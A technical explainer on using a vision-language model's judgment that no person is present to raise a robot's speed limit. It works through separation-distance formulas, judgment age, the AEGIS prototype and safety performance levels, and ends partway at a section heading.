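# Using an AI model's judgment that no one is present to let a robot move faster

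## Why a robot's speed depends on whether people are near

Robots that share a space with people generally have two speed limits, a low one for when somebody is close and a high one for when nobody is. For example, a wheeled robot with one arm might restock warehouse shelves. While a worker stands in the aisle, the arm moves at no more than 250 millimetres a second. When the worker seems to have left, a camera above the aisle sends a picture to an AI model, which is asked whether anyone is there. The model returns "no", and the control software raises the limit to 1.6 metres a second. A one-metre reach to a shelf now takes about 0.6 seconds instead of four. But if the worker has only crouched behind a pallet, the arm is swinging past a person at more than six times the speed limit for working near people.

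The speeds in this invented scene are real. The current robot safety standard caps "reduced speed" at 250 millimetres a second, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. The higher figure is the full speed of a robot arm that tightened screws on an engine block in Bricher and Müller's *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (2025).

Factories already change a robot's speed depending on whether people are near, using laser scanners and similar safety-rated sensors, which engineers have designed and assessed to a stated level of reliability. An AI model that analyzes images is a different kind of instrument, and whether it could replace the scanner depends first on the purpose of the speed limit.

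### Two ways of protecting people

Speed and separation monitoring aims to avoid any contact by tying the robot's permitted speed to its measured distance from the nearest person. The protective separation distance is the shortest distance at which, at any given moment, the robot can still stop before a person reaches it. The robot must slow down or stop before the person gets closer than that. A faster robot takes longer to stop, so it needs more empty floor around it.

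Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, describe two working factory cells that follow this principle. A laser scanner watches two zones around the robot, an inner protective field and an outer warning field. When someone steps into the protective field, the robot stops. When the warning field is clear, it runs at full speed. In between, its speed rises in a straight line with the person's distance *d*:

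speed = full speed × (*d* − *d*₀) / (*d*₁ − *d*₀)

Here *d*₀ is the edge of the protective field and *d*₁ is the edge of the warning field. If the edges were at 1.5 and 3.5 metres, the robot would move at half speed when a person was 2.5 metres away.

Power and force limiting assumes the opposite, that robot and person will sometimes touch, and keeps that contact too weak to injure. The limits cover both force and pressure, and engineers distinguish contact that clamps a body part (such as a hand against a table) from contact that only pushes it away. The energy of a moving arm grows with the square of its speed, so in practice the force limits also limit speed. Bricher and Müller ran the arm against a force gauge ten times at each of five speeds and used the readings to derive the highest permissible speed for each part of the body.

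Limiting a robot's force protects even people its sensors miss, while speed and separation monitoring protects only those they detect. But monitoring can allow higher speeds. Because it is meant to prevent contact, the available distance limits the robot's speed, rather than how much force a human body can tolerate. For this reason, Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, expect monitoring to remain the better choice for many applications that need higher speeds.

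The two strategies also work together. Bricher and Müller let their arm run fast when people are at a distance and slow to a force-limited speed when someone comes close. In such a system, correctly judging that the room is empty saves time because the robot can run at the higher speed, but a wrong judgment leaves a person next to a robot that is moving faster than the contact limits allow.

### Where the rules stand

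The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) listed both strategies in its 2011 robot standard but gave almost no detail on how to carry them out. It provided the detail in a 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots*. The specification applies only to industrial robots, although ISO says the principles can be useful in other areas of robotics.

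In February 2025 most of that content moved into a full standard, ISO 10218-2:2025, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2*. Hartmann and colleagues compared the documents clause by clause and found that the formula for the protective separation distance is now in a normative annex, which makes it binding. The tables of force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body are in an informative annex, as guidance that the main text refers to.

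The 2025 standard also drops the term "collaborative robot". Only an application can qualify as collaborative, and an application includes the task, the workpieces and the supporting equipment as well as the arm. Replacing a scanner with a camera and a model therefore changes the application, even if the arm stays the same, so somebody has to assess the application's risks again.

ISO still publishes the old specification, which can cause confusion. ISO last confirmed it in 2022 and changed its status to "to be revised" in June 2025, yet the life-cycle entry for the preliminary revision project reads "abandon". The 2025 standard is the one to design by. A US version, R15.06-2025, followed in September 2025, according to Wiley Industry News' *ANSI and A3 publish revised R15.06 industrial robot safety standard* (2025). In the European Union, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing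 Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) gave the standard legal weight on 7 September 2026. Authorities now presume that a machine built to the standard meets the Machinery Directive requirements that the standard covers. The decision's listing of the standard lapses on 20 January 2027, when a new regulation replaces the directive.

None of this applies in the home. ISO wrote the 10218 series for workplaces where the public is excluded or has restricted access and the people admitted are working adults. A rule that assumes a walking adult does not carry over easily to a toddler on the floor. Hartmann and colleagues note that Part 1, which is for robot manufacturers, expressly excludes consumer products for domestic use. Household robots fall under a separate standard for service robots, ISO 13482, whose 2014 edition is due for replacement. The new edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for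 service robots*, had reached the final-draft stage by mid-2026. Another working draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, is to cover what industrial and service robots have in common. According to its scope, service robots may operate around people of any age or ability.

### Scanners and vision-language models

Presence sensing means detecting that a person or object is in a watched area. The usual devices are the laser scanner, which sweeps a beam across a flat plane and times the reflections, and the light curtain, a row of beams that a body interrupts. Neither recognises people. Bricher and Müller point out that a laser scanner cannot tell a human from any other moving object, so a passing cart slows the robot just as a worker would. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* addresses the same problem in cells where other robots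 and driverless vehicles deliver parts. Slowing for objects wastes time, but it also means that a scanner's "clear" signal has a simple meaning, which is that nothing at all is in the plane.

A vision-language model is an AI model, trained on images and text, that answers questions about a picture in words. An operator can ask it whether a room is empty without anyone having to program a detector for the purpose. If the model answers that no person is in the space, that answer is an absence judgment. An absence judgment has to establish more than the scanner's "clear" does, because the room in the picture is usually full of things, and the judgment is correct only if none of the coats, boxes and blankets is a person or has a person behind it. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes general-purpose AI models that can already run robots, so the model that judges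 the room could well be the one that moves the arm.

### A wrong "yes" and a wrong "no"

A model that watches for people can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm, where the model reports a person who isn't there, wastes time. Bajrami and colleagues count the time lost to a needless stop as the stop itself, the restart and the time the robot needs to get back up to speed. A miss, where the model judges that no one is present while a person or animal is in the space, removes the protection when they need it.

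Under ISO/TS 15066, any detected failure in the safety-related controls must bring the robot to a protective stop. But when the model misses a person, the control system detects no failure, because the camera and the software are both working normally.

Staff are also more likely to notice false alarms than misses. A false alarm makes the robot stop in front of them for no reason, while most misses have no visible effect because the robot usually happens not to hit the person it failed to detect. A team that adjusts the system in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it less and less sensitive, even as its record seems to improve. This is a reason to distrust a long run without accidents as evidence that the system's judgments were right.

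A robot that slows down when it detects someone still relies on judgments that no one is present, even if its software never explicitly checks whether the room is empty. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) put a two-armed robot on an electric-motor production line without a fence. A neural network monitors the surroundings through a laser-based 3D sensor. The robot slows when the network detects an external object in the outer zone and stops when it detects one in the inner zone. Otherwise it runs at normal speed, so the controller treats the lack of a detection as an empty space. This can be wrong, because detectors sometimes miss people who are in view. In Bricher and Müller's tests, the person-recognition method found no human body at all for some poses.

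A controller can use the same camera and model in two ways. It can move the robot fast unless the model detects a person, or it can move the robot slowly unless the model has made a recent, positive finding that the space is empty.

| Situation | Fast unless someone is seen | Slow unless emptiness is shown |
|---|---|---|
| The model reports a person | Slow | Slow |
| The model correctly reports an empty room | Fast | Fast |
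| No report arrives (crashed program, lost connection) | Fast | Slow |
| The model reports an empty room, but someone is there | Fast | Fast |

The second design's whole advantage is in the third row, and it is considerable because programs crash and networks drop out. This design also requires the designer to decide how much of the room the camera must cover, and how recent the picture must be, to show that the room is empty. The fourth row is the harder problem, because no choice of default speed protects against a confident wrong answer.

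### What the extra speed is worth

Bajrami and colleagues cite a survey of German integrators, the firms that build robots into production lines, in which 75% reported that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve. They named ISO/TS 15066 more often than any other standard. One difficulty is that a large protective field permits a high speed, but the robot stops each time someone crosses the field on their way to somewhere else. Slowing down for people also makes production times hard to predict. *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) tries to solve this problem by forecasting the slowdowns.

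It is less clear how much time a learned judgment would save. Bricher and Müller used learned person detection to set a robot arm's speed. This cut the time per work cycle by up to 35% compared with an arm that always moved slowly, and by more than 15% compared with one governed by a laser scanner. Those figures come from one task and one test subject, and they stress that theirs is not a certified or deployable safety system. Bajrami and colleagues measured a 9% gain in productivity on real shop floors. They used a camera to learn where people stand and walk, and in one of the two cells the results supported shrinking the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres.

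The camera produced a recommendation for a safety engineer to review and never controlled the robot's speed. The scanner still protected people, so a perception error could make the recommendation wrong but could not endanger anyone. The participating companies would not have allowed the installation otherwise, which seems a fair measure of how far factories currently trust such models.

Working without fences is another advantage. On Kim and colleagues' production line, a worker could walk straight up to the robot and had to load or unload it only every 12 to 15 minutes. The robot finished 108 motors in about five hours and ten minutes, or roughly 172 seconds each, compared with 159 seconds without interruptions. Interruptions, including slowing for people, therefore added about 8% to the time per motor. A robot that moved slowly all day in case somebody came near would presumably have lost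 much more time.

In homes, the case for relying on a model's judgment rests more on the lack of an alternative than on productivity. *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016) describes a method that relies on external observer systems, which engineers integrate into the robot's workcell. A flat has no workcell, and few people will install a laser scanner in their kitchen. A household robot has its own cameras, and if it is to move quickly, the evidence that nobody is near will probably have to come from them. The robot would have many chances to be wrong. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements. Households also may not need much speed, since even in a flat that really is empty, a robot can take all afternoon to fold laundry.

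## How distance and delay limit the robot's speed

Most of the distance a moving robot needs from people allows for delays in detecting them and stopping. If a person starts walking towards the robot just after a sensor has scanned the floor, both keep moving until the sensor scans again, the controller reacts and the brakes stop the robot. The protective separation distance has to cover how far both travel in that time, plus an allowance for error.

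### The formula term by term

The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 adds up six terms:

S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Sh is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and then brakes. Sr is the distance the robot covers during the reaction time, when it is still at full speed because it has not yet received a stop command. Ss is the distance it covers while braking. C, the intrusion distance, allows for how far a hand or arm can reach into the watched area before the sensor detects it. Zd allows for error in the person's measured position, and Zr for error in the robot's. According to *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance*, the robot's error is typically about 0.1 millimetres, which is small enough to ignore. The error in the person's position is larger and comes from the sensing, for example imperfectly aligned scans or a low-resolution scanner.

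The distance that the formula adds for braking grows faster than the robot's speed. While ISO was still drafting the specification, Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues (2012), in *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring*, tested an early version of the formula at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They calculated braking time as the robot's speed divided by its deceleration, and braking distance as the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. A robot moving twice as fast therefore needs four times the distance to brake. It also takes twice as long to brake, and the person keeps walking during that time.

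NIST's starting point was an older standard, ISO 13855, which tells engineers how far from a machine to put a light curtain or scanner. The current edition has a shorter formula, set out in Motion and Mechatronics' *Safety Standard EN ISO 13855 for the Positioning of Safeguards* (2025):

S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

K is the speed of the approaching person, either 1.6 metres a second for walking or 2 metres a second for a reaching arm. T is the whole time from detection to standstill. DDS is a supplement for how far somebody can reach past the protective device, and Z covers everything else that depends on the application, such as measurement error or worn brakes. There is no term for the robot's movement, because the basic formula is for a hazard that stays where it is. The 2024 edition adds one, SM, for hazards that move:

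SM = v₀ × T − (d/2) × tₘ² + (a/2) × t²

Here v₀ is the machine's starting speed, d its deceleration, tₘ the time it takes to brake, a its possible acceleration and t the response time of the safety controls. The acceleration matters for a robot that has just received permission to go faster, since it may still be speeding up when the person appears.

### A worked example

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second while the robot moves towards the person at 1.5 metres a second. The sensor and controls react in 0.2 seconds, and the robot then brakes at a constant rate, stopping in 0.3 seconds. The allowances C, Zd and Zr total 0.3 metres.

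| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person walking while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.2 + 0.3) | 0.80 |
| Robot moving before it brakes | 1.5 × 0.2 | 0.30 |
| Robot braking | ½ × 1.5 × 0.3 | 0.23 |
| Intrusion and position errors | fixed allowance | 0.30 |
| Total | | 1.63 |

So the robot needs about 1.6 metres. The ISO 13855 formula for moving hazards gives the same answer if the robot is already at full speed. K × T is 0.8 metres, SM is 0.75 − 0.225 = 0.525 metres, and the same allowances bring the total to 1.63 metres. If the robot could still accelerate at 5 metres per second squared during the reaction time, it would need another 10 centimetres.

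If a vision-language model replaces the scanner and takes 1.4 seconds to judge a picture, the person walks another 2.24 metres and the robot covers another 2.1 metres during the extra time. The distance grows from 1.6 to about 6.0 metres, although the robot, its brakes and the person's walking speed are unchanged. SafeHumanoid, a humanoid robot that sets its speed with the help of such a model, has a delay of up to 1.4 seconds.

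We can also calculate the highest permissible speed from the available distance. The table uses the same braking strength and allowances as the example and changes only the reaction time.

| Distance to the nearest possible person | Top speed with 0.2 s reaction | Top speed with 1.6 s reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1.9 m/s | robot must stand still |
| 3 m | 2.9 m/s | 0.07 m/s |
| 4 m | 3.8 m/s | 0.6 m/s |
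| 6 m | 5.2 m/s | 1.5 m/s |

With the slow model, the robot must stay still until the nearest possible person is almost 2.9 metres away, which is the distance somebody can walk in 1.6 seconds plus the allowances. Better brakes or a lighter arm would not reduce this part of the distance.

Slowing down instead of stopping does not help much either. Many systems only need to slow the robot to a speed at which contact is harmless before the person arrives. Bricher and Müller similarly left the stopping term out of their calculation because their method was meant to avoid stops. But in the example, braking from 1.5 to 0.25 metres a second rather than to zero saves only about 9 centimetres of the 6 metres.

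The 6.0 metres is too pessimistic for an arm bolted to the floor, because an arm with a reach of 1 metre cannot travel 2 metres towards anybody. For a fixed arm, but not for a mobile robot, an engineer can replace the robot's travel with its full reach and measure from the base. The person then walks 1.6 × 1.9 = 3.0 metres, and adding 1 metre of reach and 0.3 metres of allowances gives a total of about 4.3 metres.

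It is also hard to decide which delay to put into the formula, because a model's response time varies, especially when the picture has to travel over a network to a remote computer. Bricher and Müller point out that the functional-safety standards require worst-case execution times, so an average is not enough. ISO 13855 lets an engineer measure the response time ten times and use the highest value, which seems reasonable for a brake. But for a model on a shared server, ten measurements would probably miss the rare answer that takes five seconds.

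The usual solution is to have the controller slow the robot if no new judgment arrives by a deadline. The formula then uses that deadline instead of the model's actual delay. This works only if the robot moves slowly by default, unless the model has recently found the room empty. The drawback is that a tight deadline slows the robot whenever the model is a little late.

### The wait between two judgments

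So far the example has assumed that the model gets a picture the moment the person appears. In practice, the person may come in just after the camera has taken one. The robot then can't respond to them until the camera takes the next picture and the model judges it.

If the model starts on a new picture as soon as it finishes the last, the wait between pictures is 1.4 seconds and judging the next one takes another 1.4, for a total of 2.8 seconds. The person and the robot have a combined speed of 3.1 metres a second, so the distance becomes 1.63 + 3.1 × 2.8, or about 10.3 metres. If the software runs the model only once every five seconds to save money, the distance is about 21.5 metres.

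A room of four by five metres measures 6.4 metres from corner to corner. Counting only the delay, the robot could run at 1.5 metres a second only if it stood in one corner and everybody came in at the opposite one. With the wait included, no position in the room is far enough from the door, since even the bolted-down arm would need 6.6 metres. A warehouse hall has room for a distance of 10 metres, but people there walk among the robots, so that distance seldom stays clear.

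Running several copies of the model at once, each on a slightly later picture, shortens the wait between pictures. With 14 copies, a new picture could go in every tenth of a second. Each answer would still be 1.4 seconds old when it arrived, so the distance would fall only to about 6.3 metres. A smaller, faster model would shorten both the wait and the delay before each answer, making the robot safer as well as more convenient, provided the model does not miss more people.

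### How long an empty room stays empty

An absence judgment applies to the moment the camera took the picture, and the time since then is the judgment age. An answer of "nobody is here" that takes 1.4 seconds to arrive is already 1.4 seconds old, and it keeps ageing until the next answer replaces it. Each second, a person walking in at 1.6 metres a second gets 1.6 metres further into the room.

This gives each judgment an expiry time, which depends on how far the robot is from the nearest entrance. With the figures of the example, the longest permissible time from taking the picture to applying the brakes is

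time = (distance to the entrance − 1.0) / 3.1

in metres and seconds. If the nearest door is 4 metres away, the judgment expires 0.97 seconds after the picture. A model that needs 1.4 seconds would always deliver it too late to be of any use at that speed.

A scanner continually measures the distance to a person, so the controller can compare it with the required distance. A model's judgment that no one is present doesn't include a distance, so the designer must use the distance to the entrance, the nearest place where an unseen person could start. The intrusion allowance is just as hard to set, because it depends on how much of a person must be in the picture before the model reports them. A model that needs to see a head and shoulders may not report someone until their outstretched arm is well into the space.

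The other way to keep a judgment valid is to watch the entrances. Suppose every door has a switch or a light curtain that reacts in 0.2 seconds. If the room was empty when the camera took the picture and nobody has come through a door since, the room is still empty, however old the picture is. A slow model then only delays when the robot may speed up. The robot needs 1.6 metres to the nearest door instead of 6 or 10, because the door sensor now determines the reaction time.

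The controller has to record door sensor signals from the moment the picture is taken. If recording starts only when the model's answer arrives, a person who enters while the model is working will appear in neither the picture nor the record of entries. If a door sensor trips before the answer arrives, the controller has to discard the pending judgment.

"Every entrance" also includes the edge of the camera's view, if the room continues beyond it, and every spot the camera cannot see into, such as the space behind a stack of pallets. Szabo and colleagues ran into this problem with laser scanners. Their testbed had two, mounted about 0.4 metres above the floor on opposite sides of the robot and roughly 5 metres apart, yet one person could still hide another's approach by standing in the beam. They extended their software to mark regions hidden behind fixed and moving objects, but had not yet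 connected this to the part that stopped the robot. Such a map would be at least as useful for judging that no one is present, since somebody could step out of any hidden region near the robot.

### A person who is already inside

The formula's distances are meant for someone approaching the robot, so they do not protect a motionless person whom the sensor has missed. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, for instance, explains the protective separation distance using the moment when an operator or another machine enters the workspace and the robot has to slow down. A person asleep beside the robot is already in the workspace and does not trigger the door sensors. A larger separation distance does not help either, and only the robot's movement brings the two closer together.

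NIST's testbed shows that a person standing still can cause trouble even when the sensors are good. The draft specification let engineers calculate the separation distance from either a fixed maximum speed for people, which NIST set at 2 metres a second, or the speed that the scanners measured. In the worked example, the fixed speed gives a distance of 1.83 metres, while a measured speed of zero gives 0.83 metres. The shorter distance makes no allowance for the person starting to move, but someone who sets off at a walk covers 0.8 metres before the robot stops.

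The second is in the detection. Many trackers find people by comparing the current scan with a recorded background, and if the software keeps updating that background, a person who stands still long enough becomes part of it. Szabo and colleagues avoided this by keeping the recorded background fixed, but an operator then had to record it again whenever somebody moved an object. Otherwise, a person could enter undetected through the place where the object used to be.

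A vision-language model that judges a single picture does not depend on movement, which is an advantage over trackers that do. But if it misses a sleeping person once, checking again adds little evidence because the next picture will be almost identical.

### A safety margin that grows with judgment age

Most controllers store the model's last answer and act on it until a new one comes, no matter how old it is. AEGIS, a prototype from August 2026, instead widens the robot's safety margin as the answer gets older. It is a safety layer for the Niryo NED3 Pro, a small, low-cost robot arm that carries objects across a table.

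AEGIS monitors the table with one fixed Intel RealSense D435i camera, which records colour and depth. A fast geometric layer detects anything on the table that was not in a reference picture taken at the start of the movement, and keeps the tip of the arm a certain distance, called the hold radius, away from it. In the background, a small vision-language model, FastVLM-0.5B, counts the human hands in the same scene. If the count is zero, AEGIS treats whatever has appeared as an object, and the arm may go around it. Otherwise, AEGIS treats it as a person, and the arm stops.

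The developers chose a counting question because a model of this size gave the same answer every time when they asked it to pick between two labels. The model runs on a computer next to the arm and answers in under half a second, about ten times faster than the two hosted models they tried. They tested it on 20 pictures, ten with a hand or forearm in view, and it got them all right. This result is weaker evidence than it looks because they had used the same pictures to choose the question and the model.

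For each intruder, AEGIS keeps a belief between 0 and 1 that it is a person. A new answer from the model pushes the belief up or down, though never all the way, because the model may be wrong. Between answers the belief drifts back towards a cautious starting value:

belief = cautious value + (belief after the last answer − cautious value) × e^(−rate × age)

When the answer is fresh, the exponential factor is 1 and the belief is whatever the model's answer made it. As the answer ages, the factor shrinks towards zero and only the cautious value is left. The hold radius then follows from the belief:

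hold radius = size of the intruder + mechanical clearance + reaction allowance + belief × extra distance for a person + fixed buffer

On the real arm, the extra distance for a person was 48 millimetres and the fixed buffer was 12. After the model reports an object, the radius is small and the arm can pass close to it. If no new answer comes, the radius grows until the arm has to stop. In one run the radius was 158 millimetres while the model reported a hand, and it shrank to 56 when a new answer reported only an object.

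The developers compared this rule with two simpler ones. One always treats the intruder as a person, much as a light curtain does, and never uses the model. The other relies fully on the model's latest answer, however old it is. The developers tested all three rules in a simplified simulation, with 250 random variations of each scenario; in a more detailed simulation of the arm, with 30 variations of each; and on the arm itself.

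When a harmless object appeared in the simplified simulation and stayed there, the rule of always assuming that a person is present never finished the delivery, while AEGIS finished every time without a collision. Trusting the model's latest answer also completed the delivery, but when a hand reached in quickly, the simulated arm sometimes hit it because the controller was still acting on an answer from before the hand arrived.

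A stricter test isolated the effect of the answer's age. The intruder turned from an object into a person between two answers and later left, and the developers counted the runs in which the arm never moved close to the person. AEGIS was significantly safer than relying on the latest answer when neither rule had the fixed buffer, but the difference almost disappeared when both had it. The developers attribute this to the wider margin making the arm pass the intruder more slowly, so that it spends more time nearby and is more likely to be there when the object turns out to be a person. The rule that always assumes a person was the safest in this test, and AEGIS performed more like the rule that relies on the latest answer. However, no fixed assumption about the intruder did well in both scenarios, which is the best argument for using age.

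The gain was smaller in the detailed simulation. The developers reported the intruder to the controller as an object, then checked whether the arm still kept the distance a person would need. AEGIS kept that distance more often than the trusting rule did and delivered just as often.

The developers ran only 13 tests on the real arm and analysed 11 of them. Under the always-a-person rule, the arm never moved while the intruder was there, and it never finished when the box was left in place. Under the trusting rule, the arm delivered in all six runs, but in one the tool ended up inside the outline of the detected box. Under AEGIS, the arm kept clear of the box in all three runs and delivered in two. In the third, it stopped because the box was too close to the destination. Three runs without an incident give very little evidence of how often one would occur.

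The immediate cause of the one failure was a gap in detection, not the model's answer. The camera software lost track of the box for four control steps, and the controller treated the lack of a detection as an absence judgment. The arm resumed its straight path, and by the time the box was detected again, the tool was already inside its outline. Such gaps occurred in every run of that session, including those with AEGIS, so the wider margin may have absorbed them or the outcome may have been luck. Ageing could not have helped during the gap itself, because AEGIS attaches its belief to an intruder it has detected, and without one there is no radius to widen.

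Several other limits matter for anyone who wants to copy the idea:

- AEGIS started the clock when the model's answer arrived, not when the camera took the picture, so every answer was older than the software assumed. The radius was too small as a result, and the 12-millimetre buffer did not fully cover the error.
- A reply that the software could not read as a number counted as zero hands, and after a crash the controller went on using the previous answer. In both cases the arm was allowed to continue when it should have become more careful.
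- The mathematical guarantee requires the fixed buffer to be at least (1 − belief) × 48 millimetres. With 12 millimetres, the belief would have to stay at 0.75 or above whenever a person is there. A confident report of an object drops it so far that the buffer would have to be 46 millimetres.
- The hold radius protects people only from the tip of the arm. In simulation, the forearm sometimes crossed the space that the tip had to avoid.

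The developers also measured how long the arm took to stop after a hand came in. A simple skin-colour detector running at 30 frames a second recorded the moment of entry, and the arm counted as still once its joints had practically stopped moving. They used one of the slow hosted models, so the result is close to a worst case. Part of the delay came from the arm, which had to finish its current command before it could accept a new one. This wait was roughly ten thousand times as long as the geometric safety calculation, and a faster model would not shorten it. The developers conclude that the geometric layer has to handle anything that moves quickly, and that the model should only adjust the response to things that stay in view for a while.

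AEGIS is very different from a system that judges whether a whole room is empty, and it is not presented as an implementation of ISO/TS 15066. Its rule would still apply fairly naturally to a room. Instead of holding full speed until a deadline and then braking, a controller could lower the permitted speed continuously as the last "nobody is here" judgment gets older, at a rate set by the distance to the nearest entrance.

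### Setting the zones from where people stand

A camera can also do the opposite, collecting observations over several shifts so that they can be acted on slowly. Bajrami and colleagues did this in the two factory cells where a robot's speed rises linearly between the protective field and the warning field. They calculated the smallest allowed protective field with essentially the same formula as the worked example, including the walking speed of 1.6 metres a second.

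Their software tried to tell people working at the cell from people passing by. They then replayed the recorded paths against several possible protective fields. For each field they counted the stops it would have caused and worked out the speed it would have allowed. The best field was the one that lost the least cycle time overall:

lost time = cost of a stop × number of stops + cost of slowness × (1 − permitted speed / normal speed)

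With the worked example's reaction time and brakes, shrinking one cell's safety field from 1.744 to 1.435 metres, as recommended, would lower the permissible speed from about 1.6 to 1.3 metres a second. The change can still be worthwhile if the smaller field prevents enough stops. In both cells, the operators spent most of their time in a small area in front of the workpiece and rarely entered large parts of the safety zone.

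Bajrami and colleagues contrast their 9% productivity gain with the results of a method that adjusts the zones continuously while the robot moves. That method cut total task time by up to 26.5% compared with a similar dynamic method and by 60.8% compared with fixed zones, but those results assumed that the system always knew where the person was, which is not true in a working factory. The 9% gain comes from two real cells, a small but more realistic sample. Even so, no other company agreed to be a test customer, partly because changing an approved safety concept requires a new risk assessment.

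A map of where people usually stand is also a kind of absence judgment, but it is based on old observations. It can show that almost nobody enters a corner of the cell, but not whether somebody is there now. In the two cells, the scanner was still used to detect that. Bajrami and colleagues would like to adapt the zones while the robot is working, perhaps with the cameras that mobile robots already carry. They write that the perception system would then have to be safety-rated, which they expect to be considerably harder.

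## What safety-rated presence sensing guarantees, and whether a learned detector can qualify

A camera has to meet the same requirements as a safety laser scanner before it can set an industrial robot's speed by itself. Most of these requirements concern how often the device fails and what happens when it does. They have little to do with recognising people, because a scanner doesn't need to recognise anything.

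### How a scanner establishes that a field is clear

A safety laser scanner measures distance by sending out short pulses of invisible light and timing their return. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so the round trip to a wall four metres away takes about 27 nanoseconds. A rotating mirror points each pulse in a slightly different direction. A manual from the manufacturer SICK, reposted on ManualsHive, describes a scanner that covers 190 degrees in steps of 0.25 or 0.5 degrees. With half-degree steps, neighbouring beams are about 44 millimetres apart five metres away.

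An engineer defines the protective field in advance, and the scanner stores its outline. For every beam, the scanner compares the measured distance with the distance to the outline. If the measured distance is shorter, something is inside the field, and the scanner changes the signal at its safety output. According to SICK, the machine's controller has to evaluate that signal and stop the robot. The output usually consists of two wires that carry a voltage only while the field is clear, so a cut wire stops the robot just as a person in the field would.

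To avoid stopping for every insect or speck of dust, the scanner can wait until it has detected an object in several scans in a row. Rockwell Automation's devices can be set to require between 2 and 16 scans, with response times that start at 60 or 120 milliseconds. Each extra scan lengthens the reaction time and therefore the protective separation distance.

The "clear" signal has stated limits. The user chooses a resolution between 30 and 150 millimetres, roughly from a hand to a whole body, and the scanner reacts to any object at least that wide. The object also has to reflect some light, because a perfectly black coat would return no echo, just as if nothing were within range. However, the trade magazine HSM reports that SICK's microScan3 reliably detects objects that reflect only 1.8% of the light, such as black clothing.

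The scanner also tests itself, for example by checking its front window for dirt. The microScan3 can use a fixed surface, such as a wall or a door frame, as a reference. If someone knocks the scanner out of position, the distance to that surface changes and the scanner switches off its outputs. This check is also the closest a scanner comes to proving that a space is empty, because a pulse that reaches the wall and returns can't have passed through a person.

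When SICK's microScan3 scanner detects a fault in itself, at least one output in each pair is off (SICK, 2017), and the robot stops. *Safety laser scanner from SICK designed for outdoor applications* (Vision Systems Design) describes an outdoor scanner that also stops the robot in fog once visibility falls below 50 metres. A scanner that can no longer measure reliably therefore stops the robot, just as it would if it detected a person.

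A vision-language model works from the colours in a picture and does not measure whether anything stands between the camera and the wall. Its "no person" answer has no minimum object size attached, so a manufacturer cannot state on a data sheet that the model reports every body part wider than 70 millimetres. The model gives this answer when nothing in the picture looks enough like a person, even without evidence that the floor is empty. That may also happen when the lens is dirty, the light has failed or the camera keeps sending the same frame.

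Engineers can add similar self-tests. The software can check that the picture keeps changing, and every few seconds it can insert a stored picture of a person and slow the robot if the model fails to detect them. Passing this test shows that the program is running and the model still recognises the person in the stored picture, but not that it will recognise a worker in grey overalls next to a grey machine.

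### Performance levels

A safety function, such as the stop that a scanner triggers, is a part of the machine's control system whose failure would directly raise the risk of injury. ISO 13849-1, the general standard for these systems, grades the function's reliability with a performance level from a to e. The grade depends largely on how often the function fails dangerously, leaving people unprotected. A scanner that breaks down and stops the robot has failed safely, which interrupts work but does not count against the level.

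| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Years of continuous operation per failure | Example in the 2025 robot standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 | |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 | functions of very weak, slow robots |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 | emergency stop |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 | protective stop, reduced speed |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 | |

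The emergency stop ranks surprisingly low because it is only a backup. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, explain that the standards treat the red button as a supplement to the measures that protect people in the first place. They work at Siemens, which makes safety controllers, and they list what an engineer needs to know to work out a level:

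- the category, which describes the structure (in category 2, a single channel tests itself at intervals; in category 3, no single fault may remove the protection)
- the mean time until a channel fails dangerously
- the diagnostic coverage, which is the share of dangerous failures that the system detects by itself
- the resistance to common causes, such as heat or a power surge, that could disable both channels at once.

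A device needs both a low failure rate and a qualifying design to reach a high level. The microScan3 fails dangerously about 8 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour, which on its own would put it in level e, but SICK rates it at level d because the product standard caps scanners of its type at that level.

A person's safety depends on every part of the system from sensor to brakes, so the parts' failure rates must be added together. Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* gives a rate of less than 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour for each safety function of the company's arms. Adding the scanner and a Siemens safety controller, for which Ding and colleagues cite 5 × 10⁻⁹, brings the total to at most 2.65 × 10⁻⁷. This rate is well within level d and equals one dangerous failure in about 430 years of continuous operation.

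Where the individual rates are unknown, engineers have to combine the performance levels instead. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) gives the example of a stop function in which one part has level b and the next has level c, so the combination reaches b at most. If a camera and a model with no performance level replace the scanner, the whole chain has no performance level, however good the controller and brakes are.

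### The level that applies to speed and separation monitoring

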